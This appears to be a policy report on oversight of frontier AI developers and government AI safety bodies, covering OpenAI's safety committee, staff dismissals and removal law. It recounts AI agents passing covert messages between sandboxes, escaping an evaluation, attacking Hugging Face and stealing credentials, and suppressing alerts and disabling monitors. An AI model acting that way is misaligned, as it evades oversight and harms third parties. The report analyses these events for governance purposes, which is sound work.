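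Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a formal dissent channel, where someone else would present their case to keep them anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this process to resolve the dispute, which is better than a mailbox that management can ignore. Technical staff, as well as leaders, could start an emergency pause. The project might then lose days of work to a false alarm, but an engineer who saw a model escaping its controls wouldn't have to wait for a meeting.

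Whether this would restrain a president depends mostly on the board. If he could appoint and remove its members at will, they would have little more independence than his advisers. Congress could require fixed terms, confirm the members and give a few cleared legislators the board's reasons for each decision. Congress would also need to choose a court that could hear secret evidence quickly, because a project leader who started training without approval might finish before an ordinary court had decided whether it could take the case.

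## Safety oversight inside AI companies

OpenAI already has something close to the expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed for a government project. A small committee of directors can stop the release of a model, and a state attorney general can sue the company over the agreement that protects the committee's powers.

### From the testers to the committee

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends a response to a test result, company executives accept or reject it, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the executives. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI put all its safety governance under the advisory group in April 2025 and gave the group's leaders one-year terms, to combine experience with fresh views. A group leader who will soon return to an ordinary job under the same executives has a reason not to upset them,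 so the committee's oversight is important.

OpenAI set up a safety committee in May 2024, shortly after closing its Superalignment team. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the committee's first task was to review the company's safety practices for 90 days and then advise the board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was at first a member of the committee, which would oversee his own decisions. He left later that year, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee had four members, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025).

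At that stage, OpenAI's board had given the committee its powers and could take them back. That changed in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to reorganise to raise money more easily and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object.

### What OpenAI promised California

The reorganisation turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company by appointing and removing its directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to in return for the state's consent. Five of its paragraphs directly address who makes decisions about safety.

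| Paragraph | What OpenAI agreed | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests | Which decisions count as being about safety and security |
| 9 | The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | How the contract between the nonprofit and the company defines that right |
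| 10 | The committee's chair isn't a director of the company, but may attend all its board meetings and receives the safety information its board receives | What happens if the company's board doesn't receive the information either |
| 11 | The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it | Whether it can also halt training or internal tests |
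| 14 | Within a year, at least one more director will serve only on the nonprofit's board | Whether that director will join the committee |

The mission-only duty constrains directors less than it appears to. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so a director who believes that a quick release would benefit humanity can vote for it without considering profit. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Paragraph 8 bars directors from making a risky decision for profit, but they could make the same decision out of optimism, which is much harder to rule out.

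Paragraph 11 gives OpenAI's committee more power than Meta's Oversight Board, which has to work within Meta's rules. The committee can block a model that meets every threshold OpenAI has written, so it could still block one if executives loosened a threshold because the model was about to cross it.

OpenAI also can't withdraw these promises on its own, because ending the memorandum requires both parties' written consent. The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes about the memorandum, and OpenAI must warn the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. No one has similar power to enforce a founder's private promise to respect a safety team. However, the attorney general can only enforce what he can observe, and most of the committee's work is confidential.

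### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter wouldn't tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release. He answered the following May, when he testified in a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that regards the reorganisation as a loss for the public, quotes the transcript. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions it had delayed a model by asking for more data before its final review.

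The informal delays he described in his testimony imply that the committee can leave its review unfinished until the developers provide the data.

Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. This might mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee. It might also mean that the committee has asked only for delays that did little harm to the business, or that the executives had already expected. To tell which, an outsider would need to know which models the committee delayed, for how long, and whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended releasing them. One case where the committee held back a profitable model against management's advice would be better evidence of independence than many requests for data that management didn't oppose.

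The public learned even this much only because Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI could publish an annual count of delays, with a one-sentence reason for each, without revealing anything useful to a rival or an attacker.

### Decisions that never reached a release

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. This was the worst failure of the year, and it happened before OpenAI tried to release anything. Not For Private Gain's account, drawn mostly from OpenAI's disclosures, shows that OpenAI had many chances to stop the agents.

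In May, a team noticed that agents in supposedly separate sandboxes were leaving one another messages, but didn't understand what this meant. On June 27 the staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The following weekend, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, running code on its servers, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

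It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. Depending on the contract, the committee's approval right might cover a decision to resume a dangerous evaluation, but four part-time directors can't approve every evaluation a company runs. Whoever was on duty in June and July had to make the important decisions within hours, and the power to block a release didn't help them.

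OpenAI changed this part of its system the next month. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to more thorough automated investigators, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

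The new rule reverses the burden of proof that the Columbia investigators criticised at NASA. In June, OpenAI's staff apparently needed a reason to stop the evaluation, whereas they would now need a reason to let it continue. The rule also protects junior staff, because an engineer who pauses a valuable training run can say she was following instructions.

Its weakness is that it depends on the alert. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they didn't run on the evaluations involved. In October the company reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If models can interfere with alerts, the people with authority to stop the models may never receive one.

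### A part-time committee without known staff

The committee's members have other jobs, so their control over the company depends on having people who can read the logs and question the testers for them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to do this. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the reorganisation, and by September it had recruited people for its grant programmes but had no chief executive.

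The memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what it needs, the nonprofit's board decides. Most regulators have less protection because they must ask for a new budget every year. The nonprofit could also afford to hire specialists. Its stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion, and it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Ten specialists costing $1 million each would use 1% of that $1 billion.

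If the committee has no staff, that is most likely because the nonprofit's board hasn't insisted on any. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. That description is odd, because the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety. It suggests that the board may not see oversight as work that needs employees.

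It may also matter that the nonprofit and the company have almost the same directors. In September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who wasn't also a director of the company. When O'Brien described the committee, its other three members also sat on OpenAI's board. Those members are supposed to ignore the company's profits in their committee work, even though they are supposed to help it grow as company directors. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, given by the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

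OpenAI had until late October 2026 to ensure that a second director served only on the nonprofit's board. By September it hadn't named one. In July it had appointed two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI. Appointing a second nonprofit-only director would satisfy the memorandum but might not change the committee, because that director wouldn't have to join it.

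Not For Private Gain checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general and found that only five were met. It presumed that OpenAI was complying with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. Three were potentially broken: the duty to consider only the mission on safety, the commitment to provide resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Critics of OpenAI wrote the assessment, so their doubts about the company's motives deserve some caution. The number of presumptions is harder to dismiss, because even lawyers who study the agreement closely can't tell whether OpenAI is keeping much of it.

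### Teams that come and go

The committee depends on testers lower in the company, whose teams OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised. OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. When Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, left in May 2024, he said the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI closed the team that month, less than a year after creating it, and said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. In 2026 it also closed its Mission Alignment team.

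OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team shows why a promised budget may not protect a team. Nobody outside the company could check how much the team received, and the people who controlled the supply also wanted it for products. OpenAI has a better arrangement for its new monitoring system. The company requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates one of its more capable models with tools, and estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The budget therefore grows with the work, and an executive could cut it only by running models without the monitoring that the company has publicly said it requires.

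The break-up of the Preparedness team in August 2026 is more disputed. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, relays a Financial Times report that the break-up was part of a restructuring before a planned IPO. OpenAI had recruited the team's leader from Anthropic only five months earlier. But an OpenAI spokesperson had told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work, so the change may have been smaller than it seemed from the headlines.

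OpenAI continued testing after the reported break-up. About two weeks later, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which made the model more expensive to develop and harder to release. OpenAI probably wouldn't have done this if it had given up on measuring danger. But when several groups share the testing, nobody may be responsible for noticing what none of them tests.

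The turnover of the team's leaders is a clearer warning. OpenAI moved the first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. The third head, recruited from Anthropic, had about five months in the job before the team disappeared. None of the three lasted a full year, a faster turnover than that of Argentina's central bank governors between 1950 and 1989. Candela said he wanted to return to hands-on work, so not every departure was a sign of pressure. But a head of testing who leaves after eight months has little time to learn where the tests are weak or to gain the standing to oppose a release.

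### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The date comes from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The most detailed account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal investigation.

All three had worked on keeping the reasoning of AI models readable. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it to catch a model that is planning something it shouldn't. Some newer designs can think for longer while writing less down. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had proposed that AI companies agree not to pursue designs that hide this reasoning from people. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a director and a senior executive.

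On September 1 The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", but the company began looking for the source of a leak. Its security staff suspected the three researchers of giving secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

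| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports being given | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels | He was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets before sharing it |
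| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately |

OpenAI disputes the researchers' account. In a note reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which leaves the reason for her dismissal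 unclear.

The researchers deny that they gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak wrote that nobody had told him what he was supposed to have said, or when. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. His post appears in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026).

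OpenAI hasn't published what information it thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it, or what the further breach of trust was. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi notes that the company didn't claim to have explained the further breach to the researchers themselves. It is also not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee had any part in the decision.

Either account could be true. A company with valuable secrets has to be able to dismiss people who leak them, and describing the leak in public could make it worse. Executives under pressure would also find it convenient to lose three employees who were arguing against a profitable design. Outsiders can infer almost nothing from OpenAI's silence, because one would expect it in either case.

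In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Two similar cases don't settle whether safety researchers are being singled out, because they talk to outsiders more than most employees do. If they do so ten times as often, a company that enforced its rule against leaks fairly would still catch them about ten times as often.

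The effect on other staff may be the same whichever account is true. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so saying less is safest. This also matters for the committee, because its information ultimately comes from staff.

Clear rules would reduce the problem. Korbak wants companies to specify how staff may deal with outside auditors. Anthropic did this in October 2026, when it told employees that they should share information with METR except in listed categories, such as the design of its models. This gives testers at Anthropic a much better idea of what they may say.

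A company could also require an independent review of any dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect. The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. The committee could read the investigators' evidence in private and announce whether it supported the dismissals, without disclosing any secrets. Its verdict would be more convincing if most of its members weren't also OpenAI directors.

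### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic protects the independence of its board more than that of its safety staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, is a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. It can choose some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. Below the board, the Responsible Scaling Officer runs the company's safety policy and, with the chief executive, approves decisions about training and release. In October 2024 Anthropic gave this job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer.

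Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. Under its 2025 safety framework, when a model comes close to a dangerous capability, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the plan for dealing with it. Shane Legg, a co-founder, has led the AGI Safety Council, and the company's chief operating officer has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

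The next table compares the three companies' formal rules on the six features of independence. The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow the companies' own descriptions of their arrangements from 2023 to 2025.

| Feature | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust and officer | Google DeepMind's councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The nonprofit's directors | The trustees choose their successors; the company chooses the officer | The company |
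| Removal | No known protection for individual members | Trustees serve one-year terms; no known protection for the officer | No known protection |
| Budget | A right to reasonable resources, with the nonprofit's board deciding | The company funds both | The company |
| Access to information | The chair sees what the company's board sees | The trust can request information; the officer works inside the company | Members work inside the company |
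| Freedom to report or publish | Proceedings are confidential | The officer reports to the board | Internal |
| Power to stop an action | Can halt a release | The officer's approval is needed; the trust acts mainly by choosing directors | Approve the plan for a dangerous model |

OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal power to stop a release, and Anthropic's trust has the most independent method of appointment. An ideal committee would have both. At OpenAI, almost the same people choose the committee and run the company. At Anthropic, the trustees are outsiders, but trustees who disagree with a release can do little except appoint different directors and wait for them to act. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

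The trust's most direct power is that Anthropic now needs its consent before justifying a decision to go ahead by pointing to the risks its rivals pose. Executives are most likely to make that argument when competition is intense, which is when a check on them is useful.

In 2024 Kaplan held two jobs, an arrangement similar to the reporting lines at NASA's Marshall center. A safety officer who also leads research has to judge projects he helped plan. He will understand the models better than any outsider, but he will sometimes have to stop his own projects.

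Anthropic also created a channel for staff to tell the officer anonymously that the company might be breaking its own safety policy. It promised to protect them from retaliation and to let them take complaints about the officer to the board. Access to the board is essential because the officer would otherwise receive complaints about himself.

Google DeepMind's councils are most similar to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Their members have the knowledge and seniority to fix problems, and answer to the executives whose projects they review. This is a reasonable way to get good advice, but people outside the company cannot rely on it as a check. Most companies in the 2025 comparison of safety frameworks also had no independent oversight.

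### What California and the European Union require

Until recently, companies could choose all these arrangements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, including how it ensures that people carry out the promised steps. The law doesn't require an independent committee or an internal auditor, so a company with weak internal oversight can still comply if it describes that oversight accurately.

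Because companies write their own frameworks, they also influence how much the state can enforce. OpenAI (2026) said, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain argues that the newer framework is weaker because it lacks the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level and doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group the job of deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. The newer framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases, whereas the Hugging Face attack came from models under test.

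If that reading is right, OpenAI could sideline its advisory group without breaking the framework that California can penalize it for violating. Punishing companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. California could correct this by requiring specific protections, such as a right for the head of testing to report to the board.

SB 53 sets firmer rules for whistleblowers. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a court for an early order against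 the retaliation, which may come soon enough to matter when the company is about to release a model.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must tell the employee each month what it has done about her report, and must inform its directors about the reports at least every quarter. This gives the board information that doesn't pass through the chief executive.

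The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators, so a researcher who reports concerns to METR has weaker protection than one who reports them to the state. The dispute over Korbak and Balesni was about this kind of contact. As companies give more outsiders access, legislators could extend the protection to conversations with any evaluator the company has appointed.

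The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail on how a company should divide this work. Companies may sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories should assign four kinds of responsibility for serious risks: overseeing how the company manages them, managing the risks from particular activities, supporting and monitoring the people who do so, and assuring the board that the system works. The last three closely follow the three lines that banks use, and the first adds oversight by the board.

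OpenAI's committee fits the first role, its research leaders the second, and its safety staff the third. The fourth is for someone like an internal auditor, and there is none in the chain from testers to committee. An auditor could give the committee some of the help it seems to lack, for example by checking whether monitors were running on every evaluation that needed them. That check would have revealed a gap before the Hugging Face attack.

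The code also says companies should give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and give those who assess risks enough independence to reach unbiased conclusions. It initially lets companies decide how much is enough. An official could compare the computing power a team requested with what it received much more easily than judge whether the team's conclusions were independent.

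On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had agreed to the memorandum a year earlier, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the results of OpenAI's internal system. According to the Los Angeles Times, he alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and he blames a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it was being singled out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, and said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has yet tested the allegations.

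The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the case relies on public nuisance and unfair competition laws. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI had promised in a signed memorandum to give the attorney general timely information about its operations at regular meetings. If the accusation is true, even a state official with that agreement and subpoena power has struggled to find out what happened inside the company.

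Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. A judge would find it hard to decide whether directors had thought only about the mission when they approved a risky test, but could more easily order the company to keep its monitors running, give the committee its own staff, and tell the committee whenever a model escapes.

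## AI safety bodies inside governments

California's attorney general depends largely on the information OpenAI gives him. National governments have tried to rely less on what companies tell them by hiring people to test models directly. Around the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the bodies that became the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024, mainly to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

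The table compares the three on the six features of independence, after two rows on where they sit and what law they rest on.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | The European Commission's digital department |
| Statute | None of its own | None of its own | The AI Act sets its main duties and powers |
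| Appointment | The department chooses the head | The Commerce Department chooses the head | The Commission chooses the head |
| Removal | The department can replace the head, within civil service rules | The administration can replace the head | The Commission can move the head, within EU staff rules |
| Budget | A share of the department's money | A share of NIST's money | A share of the Commission's money |
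| Access to information | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary agreements with companies | Can demand documents and access to models |
| Freedom to publish | No legal right | No legal right | The Commission decides |
| Power to stop an action | None | None | The Commission can restrict or recall a model and fine its developer |

Only the EU office can compel a company to act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly cover models on the European market, so they would be less useful against a failure inside a company's own test systems, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

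The American, British and EU AI safety bodies all work alongside people who promote AI. The American and British bodies belong to departments that are supposed to help business grow, and the EU office itself runs programmes to get more Europeans using AI. Nuclear regulators did badly under similar arrangements.

The EU has partly made up for this with a scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts. The Commission selects them, but they must be independent of AI developers, and the AI Act forbids them to take instructions from anyone. Their opinions are therefore better protected than those of any of the three bodies. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal alert, and the office decides whether to act on it. They have less power than the office to get information, because they must ask the Commission to demand it from a company,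 and the Commission may refuse.

### New names in London and Washington

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, thought the change was mostly branding. Reich, a Stanford philosopher, had worked until that January at the American institute, which had concentrated on much the same national security risks.

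The US followed in June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The administration said it wanted more emphasis on innovation.

Lutnick could do this easily because Congress had never authorised the institute or, according to Reich, funded it. It ran on what Reich called "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget, and Stanford paid Reich's salary while he worked at the institute. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that by January 2026 the White House's science adviser was telling legislators that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and that the sponsor of a bill to put CAISI into law thought it needed nearly $100 million a year.

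### Two directors and an order to stop publishing

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had only just realised he had worked at Anthropic. The Pentagon was then in a dispute with the company, which, according to Asterisk, had refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But a Commerce Department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided on someone else before Burns finished the hiring process.

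A government has good reason to be careful about a tester who recently worked for a company he will test. But Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and the reports mention only Anthropic as the problem. If the reports are right, the objection was to Anthropic rather than to conflicts of interest in general.

His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The department gave no reason, according to CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official suggested everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over while he looked for a permanent head. At the time, CAISI was testing unreleased models from five companies, each of which could withdraw at any time.

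Between Fall's arrival and his departure, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop releasing its evaluations. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction in June, and Gizmodo's summary of that report names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials.

A week before the report, President Trump had signed an executive order giving part of CAISI's work to other agencies. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that companies may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before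 release. According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft set this period at 90 days, and some officials thought the new group would duplicate CAISI's work.

The NSA has expertise that CAISI lacks, but CISA was an odd choice to take on more work. It had lost more than 1,000 people, a third of its staff, and had not had a Senate-confirmed head since Trump returned to office, according to *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak and Smalley, 2026).

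Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected to the reported order. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI keep working and to publish its research where possible. He pointed out that CAISI had published reports warning businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### What elected leaders may change

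Elected leaders are entitled to decide which risks a safety team studies and what the government does about them. If a minister moves testers from studying bias to studying biological weapons, voters can judge that choice. But if the minister dislikes a result and therefore changes it, hides it or punishes the testers for it, he is interfering with their findings.

Outsiders usually can't see an official's motive for a rule, but they can look at when he announced it and what it covers. The rule is probably policy if he announced it before the results arrived and applies it to good and bad news alike, but probably not if it appeared the day after an awkward report and covers only similar reports.

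By this test, both renamings were changes of policy. Choosing a director for political reasons doesn't interfere with any particular finding either, since Burns had not produced one, but the next director can learn from it what might get her dismissed.

The order to stop publishing is harder to classify. A report on how well a model attacks hospital software could help an attacker, and a complete ban at least treats all results alike. The new classified process is more worrying on this point, because if the NSA's director can share results case by case, he could release the reassuring ones and withhold the rest without outsiders knowing. Tech Policy Press adds that secret assessments are hard to contest, which also affects companies that think the NSA has judged their models unfairly.

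The government could keep the details secret and still publish a list of the models it has tested, with the date of each test and whether the model crossed a threshold. A few legislators with security clearance could read the full reports. The government could apply the same disclosure rule to American and Chinese models, because publishing only the flaws in foreign products promotes domestic ones.

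### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office among its other members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

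The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also review how the government learns about breaches and hacks involving AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. This review could be useful because OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

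Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would help the country deal with the dangers. This position is coherent, and a president may appoint people who hold it, but a group that starts from the view that speed makes the country safer is badly placed to discover if that view is wrong. The force is best seen as a policy team for the president. It would be a poor replacement for CAISI, whose testers can reach conclusions without taking a position on who should win the race.

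### Whom a president can dismiss

A law could protect CAISI's director by allowing her dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. For most of the last century, Congress protected the leaders of many agencies this way. The Supreme Court approved the practice in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission over policy. The Court reasoned that the commission's work resembled that of a legislature or a court, so Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss its members.

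The Court later narrowed the exception. *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) struck down removal protection for an official who ran a powerful regulator alone. It still allowed such protection for boards of experts without substantial executive power, and for "inferior officers", who work under another official and have limited duties.

On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to dismiss at will anyone who uses it on his behalf. The FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies, or sues them. Dozens of other boards do similar things,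 so their members have probably lost their protection from at-will dismissal too. Trump's dismissal of a nuclear regulator in 2025 now looks lawful. The head of the FTC, who sits on Clayton's task force, knows that the president can remove him for any reason. The ruling also weakens Asterisk's plan to base technical help for the states at the FTC.

Chief Justice John Roberts defended the ruling by arguing that officials whom the president can remove stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted by Texas Standard. This is a serious argument, similar to the democratic objection to giving a safety team a veto, but it is less convincing when applied to officials who only measure risk. Voters can hold a president responsible for releasing a dangerous model only if they learn it was dangerous, and the president can dismiss the officials who would tell them.

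The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep the protection for Federal Reserve governors. Trump had tried to remove Governor Lisa Cook over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Court held that he had to give her notice and a chance to answer first, and that judges could keep her in office while the case continued. It didn't decide whether he had good enough cause.

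The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently because it saw it as the descendant of a national bank that the first Congress had created and the president didn't control. An AI institute might have an equally good economic case for insulation from the president, but that wouldn't help much in court, because the exception depends on what Congress did in the 1790s.

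### What a statute could still protect

CAISI's director may be an inferior officer. A House draft from June 2026 would establish CAISI in law and have the commerce secretary appoint its director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). *Slaughter* left open whether Congress can still protect inferior officers from dismissal, so such a protection might survive, but a director would be unwise to rely on it. The ruling may also affect ordinary civil servants.

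Congress has safer options. It can give CAISI duties that the commerce secretary can't cancel, such as testing every frontier model and reporting to named committees by a fixed date. It can require the Senate to confirm the director, which makes it harder to install someone chosen only for loyalty. It can also require a minimum number of board members, or some support from the other party, before an agency acts. The Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind. But the Congressional Research Service warns that they can slow an agency down or stop it from acting. That would be a serious problem for a body with a few weeks to test a model.

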